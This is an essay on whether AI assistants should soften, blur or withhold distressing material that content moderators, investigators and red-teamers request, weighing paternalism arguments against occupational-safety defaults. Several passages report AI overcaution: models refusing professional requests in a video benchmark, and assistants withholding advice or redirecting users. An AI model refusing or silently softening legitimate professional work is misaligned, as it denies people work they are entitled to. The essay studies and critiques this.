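# Should AI assistants shield professional users from distressing material they ask for?

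## Who asks for distressing material, and what an assistant can do

AI assistants are programs that run on large language models and take requests in ordinary language. The leading ones now accept images and audio as well as text, and some accept video. People who use them at work sometimes ask for material that can harm whoever looks at it, such as footage of a killing or a child's account of abuse. An assistant can provide that material, or it can shield the user by softening it, covering part of it or withholding it. Shielding here means any step an assistant takes, for a user's own sake, to reduce that user's exposure to material they have asked for. It is hard to decide whether to shield professionals, because many of them cannot do their jobs without the material and it injures some of them.

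### The people who ask

Content moderators decide which posts a platform should remove, restrict or leave alone. *Invisible workers, hidden dangers*, by Spence, DeMarco and Martellozzo, puts the number of moderators at more than 100,000 worldwide, spread across platforms, contractors and a few charities. Many work from a queue, where each decision brings up the next flagged item. Employers expect them to agree with a manager or quality assessor 95 per cent of the time, and many judge posts in a language that is not their own. A moderator could use an assistant to translate a caption, for example, or to describe what happens in a clip.

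Platforms are cutting moderation jobs. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok is moving to AI-first moderation. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta staff complain its AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta says its newer systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against content that breaks its rules. Both can be true if the systems make fewer mistakes on average but more where context matters. The remaining moderators would then see fewer clips, but a larger share of those clips would be difficult.

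Digital forensic examiners in police forces decide whether the person in an image is a child and grade how indecent the image is. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024) describes crime analysts who compare sexual offences to see whether one person committed several, using victims' statements, transcripts and recorded interviews. AI is already used for related tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes products that transcribe body-camera audio and draft the officer's report from it. Defence lawyers were using generative AI to search the same kind of footage by 2023, according to Axios' *AI helps defense attorneys sift through police body cam videos* (2023), which covered a company called JusticeText. Journalists and human rights investigators check footage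 of attacks and read testimony, often in translation.

People who work to make AI systems safer also ask for distressing material. Data labellers sort content into categories so that developers can train or test a model. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) used thousands of videos that professionals had labelled to compare AI models with human reviewers. Red-teamers attack a model to find out what harmful output it will produce. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) stress that this differs from reviewing, because a red-teamer plays the part of a malicious user, coaxes out the disturbing text or image, documents it and starts again. The model under test produces the material, so softening its output for the tester's sake would spoil the test. Many people do more than one of these jobs. Of the 67 content workers Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed for *AURA*,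 25 combined at least two of moderation, labelling and red-teaming.

These users ask an assistant to show, describe, transcribe, translate, summarise or classify material, and these tasks differ in how much of it reaches the user. A classification can be a bare label, though the models in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) return a verdict, a category of harm and written reasons. A faithful translation conveys everything the speaker said. A description falls somewhere between, because the assistant has to choose how much detail to give and no amount is neutral.

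### How looking can injure

The best-described injury is secondary traumatic stress, in which exposure to other people's suffering, rather than direct danger, causes symptoms almost identical to those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A core symptom is the intrusion, an unwanted and involuntary memory of something seen. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) told the moderators they surveyed that such memories can follow a reminder or "come out of nowhere".

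To explain how a stranger's trauma can come back like that, Woodhams and Duran start from a model of PTSD that the psychologists Anke Ehlers and David Clark published in 2000. In that model, a memory returns easily and makes the danger feel present when it is rich in sights and sounds but poorly connected to a time and context. An analyst who has studied an assault in a nightclub never lived through it, so the memory has no clear place in her own past, and an evening at a club can trigger it months later. Woodhams and Duran propose that video with sound carries more risk than text because it supplies more sensory detail.

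That is a prediction from theory, and they call for long-term studies to test the model. The prediction also doesn't mean that text is safe, because someone who reads about an attack may picture it with images from her own memory, which ties the stranger's trauma to her own life. This matters for assistants because much of their output is text.

Spence and colleagues distinguish secondary traumatic stress from three other conditions associated with the work: burnout (exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment), compassion fatigue (which comes from the constant use of empathy), and vicarious trauma (which also changes how people see themselves and the world). Unfairness and lack of control at work contribute to burnout, and blurring distressing material does not fix workplace problems such as quotas.

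Psychiatry has recognised exposure through a screen since 2013, though only for people at work. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, fifth edition (DSM-5), is the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses. Its criteria for PTSD, which SAMHSA's *Trauma-Informed Care in Behavioral Health Services* (2014) reprints, begin with exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. A person can meet that condition in four ways:

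1. by living through the event;
2. by witnessing it in person;
3. by learning that it happened to a close relative or friend;
4. by "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of it, as when police officers hear the details of child abuse again and again.

A note to the fourth type of exposure in the DSM-5 criteria for PTSD excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures "unless this exposure is work related". Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) shows that the later text revision keeps the note. Watching footage of killings can therefore meet this criterion only if the viewer does it for work, as a content moderator does.

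The rule determines who can receive a diagnosis, but it is poor evidence about who suffers. *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring* reports high rates of PTSD among people who were only indirectly exposed to the attacks of 7 October 2023 in Israel. Their risk rose with the number of gory videos they watched in the first week.

To be diagnosed with PTSD, a person who meets the criterion must also have at least one intrusion symptom, at least one kind of avoidance, two or more changes in thinking or mood, and two or more changes in arousal, such as poor sleep or constant watchfulness. These must last longer than a month and cause real distress or impairment. Only a small minority of people who go through potentially traumatic events develop PTSD.

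Some distressing work falls outside the criterion. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5* explains that the 2013 edition narrowed the definition of trauma after critics had called the older one too inclusive. A moderator who reads racist abuse all day may suffer from it without having experienced a "traumatic event" in the manual's sense, unless the abuse involves threats of death, injury or sexual violence. The wording leaves it unclear whether the details of a killing count when a model invented it for a red-teamer, but Pendse and colleagues cite reports of nightmares, intrusive thoughts and PTSD symptoms among red-teamers.

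### Shielding, and refusals that have other grounds

An assistant may decline a request for reasons unrelated to the user's wellbeing. A reason for holding back counts as shielding if it would not apply to a user whom nothing could upset.

Arguments about paternalism don't apply to refusals that are required by law or that protect people other than the user. Most countries make it a crime to possess or share child sexual abuse material (CSAM), with narrow exceptions for police and authorised bodies. A company that blocks it is obeying the law and protecting children, and would have to block it even for a user who wouldn't find it distressing. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, an announcement of November 2026, describes a new detection tool and support for the police investigators who handle these cases. Refusals can also protect other third parties, as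 when a user asks an assistant to identify the victim in a leaked video.

Safety tests can fail to distinguish between users' reasons for asking for distressing material. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to describe 100 videos of pornography, violence, self-harm and hate speech, and scored refusal as the safe response. Claude 4 Sonnet refused 73.9 per cent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 1.5 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures are weak evidence about today's assistants. The scoring made no allowance for users with a professional reason to ask, so it rewarded what a moderator would call over-refusal, which means turning down a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such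 as "I'm sorry" and "please note", so a model that gave a polite warning and then a complete description could have been counted as refusing.

Moderators who developed PTSD have sued Microsoft and Facebook, so an employer that blurs images may be trying to protect its workers, avoid lawsuits, or both.

Shielding that overrides the user is a form of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions for paternalism: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person hasn't consented, and the only motive is that person's good. A moderator who switches on greyscale for herself has consented, so this isn't paternalism.

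Soft paternalism permits interference only when a person's choice is not informed or not voluntary. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes such an action as "not chosen in a substantially voluntary way". Hard paternalism permits interference even when the choice is informed and voluntary. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and will let him go if he does. A hard paternalist may keep holding him. An assistant that followed soft paternalism would make sure the user knew what a file contained and then open it.

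### Seven options and one moderator

Suppose a moderator has to review a ninety-second phone video of a knife attack, with a caption she cannot read. She asks the assistant in her review tool to describe the video in enough detail for her to apply the platform's policy. The tool can also display video frames next to the description.

How much detail a moderator needs depends on the policy. Under its *Violent and Graphic Content* policy, for example, Meta removes videos that show dismemberment, exposed organs, bone or muscle, burning people or throat-slitting, unless the setting is medical. It leaves up other videos of a violent death, but only for adults and behind a warning screen. If the caption expresses pleasure in the suffering, Meta generally removes those videos too. "A man is badly hurt with a knife" is therefore too vague for the moderator to apply the policy. She may need to know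 where the blade went and what it exposed, and those are the details most likely to stay with her.

Her assistant has seven broad options, ordered roughly from least to most interference with her choice. They are not ranked by how much harm they prevent.

1. Full delivery. The assistant recounts the attack in order, names the injuries, translates the caption and shows the frames unaltered. She can decide at once.
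2. A short notice. She gets all of the above after a line telling her that it describes a fatal stabbing.
3. A summary first, with the original on request. She reads that a man dies in a knife attack and that the caption mocks him. Under Meta's policy that is probably enough for removal, and she never has to open the rest. With a neutral caption she would have to ask about the wounds.
4. Interactive obscuring. The frames arrive blurred or in greyscale, and she can lift or adjust the effect item by item. She might clear the one frame that decides the case and leave the others alone.
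5. Fixed obscuring. The frames stay blurred whatever she does. She has to trust the written description, and if it leaves out an exposed bone she has no way of noticing.
6. A pause or limit. After a certain number of violent items the assistant makes her wait, or stops for the day. The video stays undecided or passes to a colleague, who then takes the exposure in her place.
7. Refusal. The assistant will not describe the video. Her queue still demands a decision, so she presses play and watches it with the sound on.

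The ranking is only approximate in places. A two-minute pause interferes less than a blur she can't remove, and a daily cap may interfere more than the blur. Refusal takes the most away from her, yet it can expose her to more distressing material than the full description would have.

An assistant that withholds nothing can still describe only the material it receives. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* tested some models on whole video files and others on eight evenly spaced frames plus a caption and transcript. For a ninety-second video, that is about one frame every eleven seconds. A wound that decides the case could appear only between two frames, and the moderator would then receive an unintentionally softened account.

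Someone also has to choose among the seven before the moderator types anything. This is often the operator, the organisation that builds or configures the tool, which may be her employer or its supplier. A protective default is a measure that stays on unless someone with the authority to turn it off does so. The first time the moderator opens a file, a blur she can switch off for good looks the same as one that only her manager can switch off.

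## The case for giving professionals what they ask for

One view is that an assistant should give a professional distressing material in the form she requested and let her judge whether she can bear it. Its defenders can argue that she has a right to choose, that she knows the task, that other people depend on what she sees, and that treating her as fragile is insulting. These arguments don't all support the same policy. The one about other people has little to do with her freedom and can sometimes justify restricting it.

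### Her choice

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may restrain an adult only to protect others. When an act concerns only the person doing it, other people may advise, warn and even pester him, but "he himself is the final judge".

Gerald Dworkin (1971), in *Paternalism*, distinguished two arguments in Mill. The first is that people usually know their own interests best, so outsiders who overrule them tend to do more harm than good. The second is that choosing has value in itself, however unwise the choice. Dworkin pointed out that the first argument supports only a presumption against interference, because people are sometimes wrong about their interests, and that an absolute ban on interference needs the second.

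The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg wanted a flat ban on paternalism. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he preferred to read Mill as comparing a person's authority over her own life to a country's sovereignty over its territory. Such sovereignty has no degrees. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that, on his view, it doesn't matter how large the self-inflicted harm is or how little coercion would prevent it.

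A professional at work is about the hardest person to justify overruling on either argument. In Mill's example of a damaged bridge, a bystander may use force to stop a man from crossing only if there is no time to warn him. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn the man and let him cross, because only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Watching one violent video is a risk of that sort. A content moderator knows roughly what her queue contains, and an outsider can't judge for her whether her reason for looking is good enough. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious and anyone too agitated or absorbed to think, but none of these applies to a moderator on an ordinary working day.

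Mill accepted warning labels on poisons, because no buyer could want to be unaware that the bottle contains poison. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poisons "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses. An assistant that demands proof of employment before it will describe a distressing clip obstructs legitimate uses in the same way.

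Feinberg was writing about criminal law, however, and an assistant that blurs a picture doesn't threaten anyone with criminal punishment. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, notes that Feinberg accepted taxes meant to discourage smoking, so his ban on hard paternalism doesn't obviously cover milder measures. If it covered private conduct, it would forbid a man from holding his suicidal brother back from the edge of a roof. Arneson calls an absolute ban fanaticism, because a person's good can be at enormous risk when the interference is slight.

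He is right about the absolute position. A blur that a moderator can clear with one click barely inconveniences her, and it would be odd to rule it out on principle if it spared even a few people PTSD. That still leaves a presumption against such measures, which is stronger the more a measure takes away. Dworkin made the same distinction between requiring seat belts, which leaves driving as it was, and banning mountaineering, which ends an activity that may be central to someone's life. Interactive obscuring is closer to the seat belt, while refusal and fixed obscuring are closer to the ban because they can stop her doing the job at all.

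A moderator under quota may not be choosing freely. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing humanlike AI, argues that a firm request is not evidence of autonomy when pressure or deprivation has narrowed the person's options. Its examples include domestic violence, but a moderator who needs the wage and must meet targets also has limited options.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't support shielding. A vaguer description leaves the moderator with the same quota and less information to meet it. The employer should provide the remedy, and opponents of paternalism can support that. Mill thought it undeniable that the state may require employers to protect people in dangerous jobs. Dworkin adds that a legal limit on working hours need not be paternalistic, because every worker may want the limit but would lose out by being the only one to stop early. Moderators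 who compete on speed could want a cap on violent clips for the same reason.

### One video and a thousand

A moderator who asks for a description of distressing material has agreed only to that description, but the harm may come from seeing many of them. Mill argued, in discussing slavery contracts, that a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds the thing chosen at least endurable. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices, so his staying doesn't show that he finds it endurable. Employment isn't slavery, but the same reasoning implies that a contract the moderator signed two years ago is poor evidence of what she can endure today. Someone who favors giving professionals what they ask for can accept this, because each new request is a new choice, as long as she could have stopped.

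A harder objection to answer is that each choice may be reasonable while the choices taken together are not. Dworkin distinguished three smokers. One doesn't know the risks and needs information. Another knows them and wants to quit but lacks the willpower, so restraint would help him do what he already wants. The third knows the risks but discounts them because they are remote. Dworkin admitted that he was much like the third smoker when it came to seat belts. He had made roughly the same calculation as the drivers who buckled up, but he left his unfastened because he knew the danger without feeling it.

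A new moderator could easily be in that position, because she has heard about intrusive memories in training but has never had one. A colleague with three years in the job knows a good deal about her own reactions, so the objection applies much more strongly to recruits than to veterans.

Feinberg held that the present self has authority over the future self, even to do things the later self will regret. Arneson illustrates this with young people who start smoking knowing that older smokers wish they hadn't. But Feinberg also required a choice to be "voluntary enough", and he set a higher standard the larger and more permanent the possible harm. He thought ignorance, faulty reasoning, duress and an unsuitable emotional state all made a choice less voluntary.

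Under that sliding standard, the assistant owes a moderator more information as her exposure grows. By the thousandth clip, the label would also need to include how many such clips she has opened this month and what research has found about people who keep viewing them at that rate.

A moderator can also limit her own later choices. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders, and Dworkin thinks they were right to obey the earlier command. If she decides in the morning to view at most thirty violent clips that day, an assistant that holds her to that limit in the afternoon is acting on her authority, because a request for a thirty-first clip is then a poor guide to what she wants.

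User ratings are a poor guide as well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that users gave higher ratings to real conversations that had more potential to disempower them. That weakens any argument from user satisfaction, whether for full delivery or for shielding, but it doesn't show who should decide instead. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues for AI that supports human flourishing but leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing. It lists individuals, communities, companies and democratic institutions as candidates.

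Dworkin would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere. They must show what the harm is and how likely it is, and they must use the least restrictive measure that works, even at great expense. His standard of proof is very high: "better ten men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". But he had legislation in mind, and the standard must be lower for light measures, since preventing ten cases of PTSD would clearly justify making one person click unnecessarily. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure still applies, and it counts against refusing when a one-sentence warning would be enough.

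### What she knows and the assistant doesn't

Mill's argument about results rests on how little outsiders know about the individual case. If they interfere, they have to rely on general presumptions, and he thought they were as likely as not to misapply even the correct ones.

An assistant often can't tell which details of a distressing text matter to a professional. Suppose a human rights investigator asks for a translation of soldiers talking over a body. A softened version might read "they insult the dead man". The insult could be a word that people use in only one region, which the investigator would recognise because she has listened to forty such recordings. The assistant has only this recording and no reason to think the word matters. Anyone who softens a text has to decide which details to leave out before knowing which ones the case will depend on.

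Some evidence suggests that assistants' judgements of what a user needs depend heavily on which company built them. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) gave three commercial models the same short conversations, in which a distressed person asks for something that might raise their status: a designer bag, a famous partner, or weight-loss drugs and cosmetic surgery. Each model answered 300 times. Lee counted the answers that endorsed the purchase or pursuit as a route to status, or gave recommendations that kept it open. Claude 4.6 gave no such answers, GPT 5.4 gave 274 and Grok 4.1 gave 296. In the handbag case, Claude withheld all shopping advice and asked why the user kept company with people who made them feel ridiculous.

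Those users were in visible distress and had no professional reason to ask, so the figures don't measure how often a model would shield an investigator. But the same words can get help from one product and redirection from another, which is evidence against the idea that the models were detecting what the person needed. A moderator who complains about her week before asking about the next clip might trigger the same redirection.

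Knowing the task is different from knowing one's own limits, and an assistant may eventually have useful information about a professional's limits. An assistant built into a review tool could record every clip she has opened and when her decisions began to slow. That record might be more complete than her own memory of her exposure, but it still wouldn't show why the regional insult mattered. So the argument from competence is a good reason not to alter the content of an answer, and a weaker reason not to suggest a break.

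### Victims and defendants

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of paternalism a physician who tells a widow that her husband died instantly, when he drowned horribly after his car went off a bridge. She may be better off with the lie, but her lawyer would not be, since how long the man was conscious can affect what a court awards.

This argument would hold even if hard paternalism were right. A paternalist weighs a person's freedom against her own good, but when an assistant softens a witness statement for a defence lawyer, some of the harm falls on a defendant who has not agreed to it. Softening also favours one side, such as the accused when the statement describes an assault, or the police when it describes an arrest.

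*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that assistants should be fiduciaries, bound to act in the user's interest as a doctor or lawyer is. A fiduciary may sometimes depart from what the user asks for. Considerations that might justify this include whether the harm is acute or chronic, how severe and likely it is, and whether it affects only the user or other people too. For a professional, the effect on other people can be a reason to provide distressing material, because the material may harm her but someone else may be harmed if she doesn't see it.

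Mill argued that a person's conduct is no longer hers alone to decide once she has a definite duty to the public. Nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, he wrote, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. By the same reasoning, the employer of an examiner who grades images of abuse may insist that she look closely, and may also send her home. If exhaustion makes her miss things, a daily limit protects defendants and children, so she can't object that the risk was hers to take.

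The argument from duties therefore supports accuracy, and supports her freedom only where that also serves accuracy. It doesn't require every detail, either. If a caption mocking a dead man is enough to remove the video, describing his wounds helps no victim. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how often shielding hides something important, which philosophy can't settle.

### Treating a professional as fragile

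Even if the investigator would have been better off with the softened translation, she may still have grounds for complaint. LSE's *Identity Threat* explains why with the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's idea of substituted judgement. In one example, Tina overrides Ursula's choice about where to study. Ursula may concede that Tina understands education better without conceding that Tina is entitled to run her life. Jonathan Parry (2026), in *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)*, goes further and argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. On that account, an assistant needs the investigator's permission to blur material for her benefit, for the same sort of reason that someone needs her permission to borrow her car.

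Similar ideas now appear in instructions for training models. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a written statement of how it should behave, adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In the statement, they call withholding help on the assumption that a person can't handle it "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". Another version, written as a list of rules, bars the model from withholding information because it might upset the user, but gives potential harm more weight where the setting suggests vulnerable people.

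The arguments of Shiffrin and Parry support the moral judgement "disrespectful". "Usually mistaken" is a factual claim, and the *SIGMA* experiments did not test it. They measured things like compliance with harmful requests, flattery and over-refusal, but not whether people a model treated as too fragile could cope.

There is little evidence on how users react to such treatment. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbot feedback, one participant found it "strange they were questioning my decision not to vote", and another felt the chatbot wasn't doing as it was told. Some of the irritation was with its snarky tone, which a polite assistant could avoid. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (Manir and Oates, 2026) made overprotection one of six categories in a set of 2,000 invented conversations, and penalised coercion most heavily when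 scoring a model's replies. Developers can evidently train against overprotection, but a pilot in which one person rated 24 examples can't establish how much it harms users.

Feinberg made the bolder prediction that treating adults as children will in time make them childlike and take away their power to decide. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, makes a similar case against chatbot regulation, which it compares to campus speech codes that teach students to distrust their own resilience. But a grey filter is unlikely to have this effect on forensic examiners, whose work demands difficult judgements all day.

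A better objection to the argument from respect is that a protective default applied to every moderator passes no judgement on any one of them, just as requiring hard hats for everyone on a building site insults no particular worker. That seems right for a blur the moderator can lift. But a hard hat doesn't stop workers from seeing what they're working on, whereas an assistant that leaves out a wound without saying so has decided what a moderator may know about her own case. Treating all her colleagues the same way doesn't make that respectful.

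### Full delivery with honest notice

In the version of the view that survives these objections, the assistant delivers the material in full and gives honest notice. For the knife video, the moderator would get the one-line notice and then the account she asked for. If the assistant left anything out, or had seen only some of the frames, it would say so. One of the *SIGMA* rules covers this: a model must not shorten an answer while implying that the short version is the best it can do. Lee starts from the opposite side but proposes a similar design, in which an otherwise supportive reply includes a single brief cue that doesn't interfere with the user's goal. Even *Who Does Your AI Work For?* describes its fiduciary as an adviser who respects the user's autonomy.

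An assistant can drop a content warning when it no longer informs the user. Mill justified labeling poisons on the ground that no buyer could wish not to know the danger, but a moderator reviewing her two-hundredth stabbing already knows what to expect. She should be able to turn the warning off, and to ask for a summary first if she prefers one.

Soft paternalism also allows a check in unusual cases. If a professional writes that she hasn't slept since last week's clip and keeps seeing it, she may be in the agitated state for which Mill made an exception. The assistant can then ask whether she wants the description now, in outline, or later, and follow her answer.

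All of this assumes that she can act on the notice, for example by passing the clip to a colleague or leaving it until after lunch. If she has to decide on every item in her queue within a minute, she will read the notice, dread the clip and open it anyway.

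## The case for protective defaults

Supporters of protective defaults have in mind the moderator who reads the notice, dreads the clip and opens it anyway. They would have the knife video open blurred, muted and in greyscale, and let her undo any of these with a click. A long translation would begin with an outline, and the full text would follow when she asked for it. She could still see everything, but her protection would no longer depend on her remembering to ask for it seven hours into a shift.

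### Reducing the hazard at its source

The main argument comes from occupational safety. An employer whose workers breathe solvent fumes could hand out masks and tell everyone to be careful, but safety specialists treat that as a last resort. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, ranks five kinds of measure by their general effectiveness. For the solvent they would be:

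1. Elimination: stop using it.
2. Substitution: use a less toxic one.
3. Engineering controls: extract the fumes before anyone breathes them.
4. Administrative controls: shorten shifts, train people, put up warning signs.
5. Personal protective equipment: masks.

Employers should start with the most effective type of safety control and work down. An archived version of *Hierarchy of Controls* explains that engineering controls tackle the hazard at its source, so they rank above administrative controls, such as training, and personal protective equipment, such as masks. The lower two work only if people follow the training and wear the masks properly every time, even when they are tired.

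Companies that employ moderators often start with wellness benefits rather than working conditions. In *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) quote Stefania Pifer, a psychologist who advises technology firms on moderators' care. She complains that companies "might provide Zumba and yoga and access to a counselor" without asking how rigid targets or being unable to leave the desk affect people.

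The seven options for the knife video belong at different levels of the hierarchy:

| Option | Nearest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full delivery | None | Nothing stands between her and the material |
| Short notice | Administrative | It is a warning sign, and she has to act on it |
| Summary first | Substitution | Words replace the footage unless she asks for it |
| Interactive obscuring | Engineering | It is a guard that she can move aside |
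| Fixed obscuring | Engineering | It is a guard that she can't move |
| Pause or limit | Administrative | It shortens her exposure or passes it to a colleague |
| Refusal | None, though it resembles elimination | The video is still in her queue |

This ranking differs from the ranking by interference. A summary that lets her decide the case spares her the footage without restricting her, since she can still ask for the original. A two-minute pause interrupts her but doesn't change the next clip. So people who care most about her freedom and people who care most about her health can both favour the summary. Even a complete written description counts as a substitution if she would otherwise have watched the video and if Woodhams and Duran are right that text carries less risk than footage with sound.

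According to the archived NIOSH page, elimination and substitution can be cheap while a process is being designed but are hard to introduce later. That is a reason to decide how an assistant presents violent material before a company builds a review operation around the assistant.

The comparison with solvents fails in one respect, because a moderator may need to see the distressing material to do her job, whereas no factory worker needs to breathe fumes. This counts against permanently obscuring material for anyone who has to judge it, even though engineering controls rank high in the hierarchy of controls. The hierarchy better supports obscuring that the moderator can remove, though how much this protects her depends on how often she removes it.

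### Some setting has to come first

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a reason to think such a guard restricts her freedom very little. In one of their examples, the manager of a school cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what children take. Since no arrangement is neutral, they argue, the manager may as well pick the one that leaves the children better off, as long as every dish stays within reach. They make the same case for pensions. Employers who enrol new staff automatically and let them opt out get many more savers than employers who wait for staff to sign up, although the staff have the same options.

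A video has to open in some state, so full colour and full volume is a default even if nobody thought about it. A tool that opens clips blurred can offer the moderator the same choices as one that opens them clear, differing only in what she sees if she does nothing.

A default blur adds one click for each video a moderator needs to see clearly. Moderators told the news agency AFP that they had 55 to 65 seconds for each video and got through 387 to 458 items a day, though Meta says its reviewers have no quotas. If lifting a blur takes one second, a moderator who lifts it every time loses six to eight minutes a day. That is a small loss, but it is enough time to review six to eight videos at that pace, so an employer who wants the blur should lower the moderator's daily target by that number.

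Defaults work because people tend to leave them alone, which creates a tension in this argument. A blur protects nobody if moderators lift it on every clip, but some who leave it on out of habit or haste will misjudge wounds they could have seen. An employee who never looks at her pension settings mostly affects her own retirement, whereas a moderator who never lifts the blur may leave up a video that should have come down. A protective default is therefore easiest to defend where the hidden material seldom affects a decision, as with thumbnails in a queue or photographs in a case file that a lawyer is searching for a date.

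### Consent in a precarious job

Thaler and Sunstein's argument would hold even for someone choosing under good conditions. Soft paternalists add that many moderators choose under bad conditions, which matters on Feinberg's sliding standard of voluntariness.

Some moderators say nobody told them what the job involved. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports the testimony of a 32-year-old Kenyan who received no warning at his interview. On his first day he watched militants kill five bound men after making them dig their own graves. He stayed because he didn't want to lose a job he had just started. Meta and its contractors deny the moderators' claims and say professionals at the workplace looked after the moderators' mental health.

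Non-disclosure agreements make it harder for recruits to learn about the risk from people who have faced it. The *Scola v Facebook Complaint* (2018), which began the best-known American case, omits some allegations because the moderator who brought it feared that Facebook would use such an agreement against her. An exit form in the newer Kenyan case forbids former staff to discuss the work for five years.

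Disclosure doesn't make the choice free, either. InsideHook's *Facebook to Pay Traumatized Moderators $52 Million in Legal Settlement* mentions a form on which contractors' moderators acknowledged that the work could give them PTSD. Someone who needs the wage will sign it. She also knows how easily she could lose the job. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports one round of cuts at an outsourcing firm, and The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) describes another in Barcelona, where 2,062 people lost their jobs in 2025. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that African moderators can't skip an item even when they find it too graphic, so the fact that such a moderator opens a clip is very weak evidence that she is willing to see it.

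A worker can lift a blur and get the full information to meet her quota, which a vaguer answer would not give her. The blur changes what she sees before she has made a decision, and with under a minute per item, she will often not have made one.

The argument from weak consent applies far better to outsourced moderators and data labellers than to the other professions. A human rights investigator who chose her case and can leave a recording until tomorrow has consented more fully. For her, a protective default needs another justification, such as keeping her from being surprised by a file she thought was harmless.

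### *Scola v. Facebook* and the later suits

Moderators have argued a version of this view in court. In September 2018 Selena Scola, who had reviewed posts for Facebook through a contractor, sued the company in San Mateo County, California, and others joined her. According to Simpluris's summary, the lawsuit claimed that Facebook had helped draft safety standards that included "altering the resolution, audio, size, and color of trauma-inducing images", then failed to apply them. If so, Facebook knew about such measures years before it agreed to provide them.

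The two sides reached a preliminary settlement in May 2020, and the court gave final approval in 2021. *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands*, by the plaintiffs' lawyer, Williams, reports that the settlement provided $52 million for more than 14,000 people who worked for Facebook's vendors in four states. Each could receive $1,000 for medical screening. Those with a qualifying diagnosis could claim the cost of treatment and up to $50,000 in damages, depending on how many people applied.

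Accounts of the viewing tools differ on whether they were defaults or options. IPS News (2020) lists "muting audio by default and changing videos to black and white", with 80 per cent of moderators due to have the tools by the end of that year. Tubefilter's *Facebook Agrees To Pay $52 Million To Content Moderators* (2020) describes tools that allow muted, black-and-white viewing, and gives the end of 2021 as the deadline for all moderators to have them. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Scarred Facebook moderators to get $52M for mental health*, which relies on a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the tools give moderators more control over how they view images. Most likely, the sound stayed off until a moderator turned it on, and greyscale was optional. If so, the settlement supports one protective default and some optional tools, but not a blur that a moderator can't lift.

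The Facebook settlement is weak legal authority because it didn't establish that showing moderators unaltered images breaches a duty of care. Facebook denied the allegations and accepted no liability, as Top Class Actions notes. The scholar Sarah Roberts, whom Steiger and colleagues quote, only speculated that firms may be liable if they do too little to shield workers. Williams's firm also sued YouTube, and in 2022 a court preliminarily approved a settlement of about $4.3 million, plus about $3.9 million in injunctive relief. The firm brought a similar suit against TikTok the same year.

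The Kenyan courts have said more about who owes the duty. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing firm Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over issues including irregular pay, union-busting and poor mental health support. After Meta closed the Sama hub, another 183 moderators sued in March 2023 over their dismissal. Meta answered that it had no base in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that a judge nonetheless held Meta to be the "true employer", partly because the moderators reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. In June 2023 the court ordered Facebook to provide psychiatric care while the case continued. Mediation then failed, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both suits to proceed.

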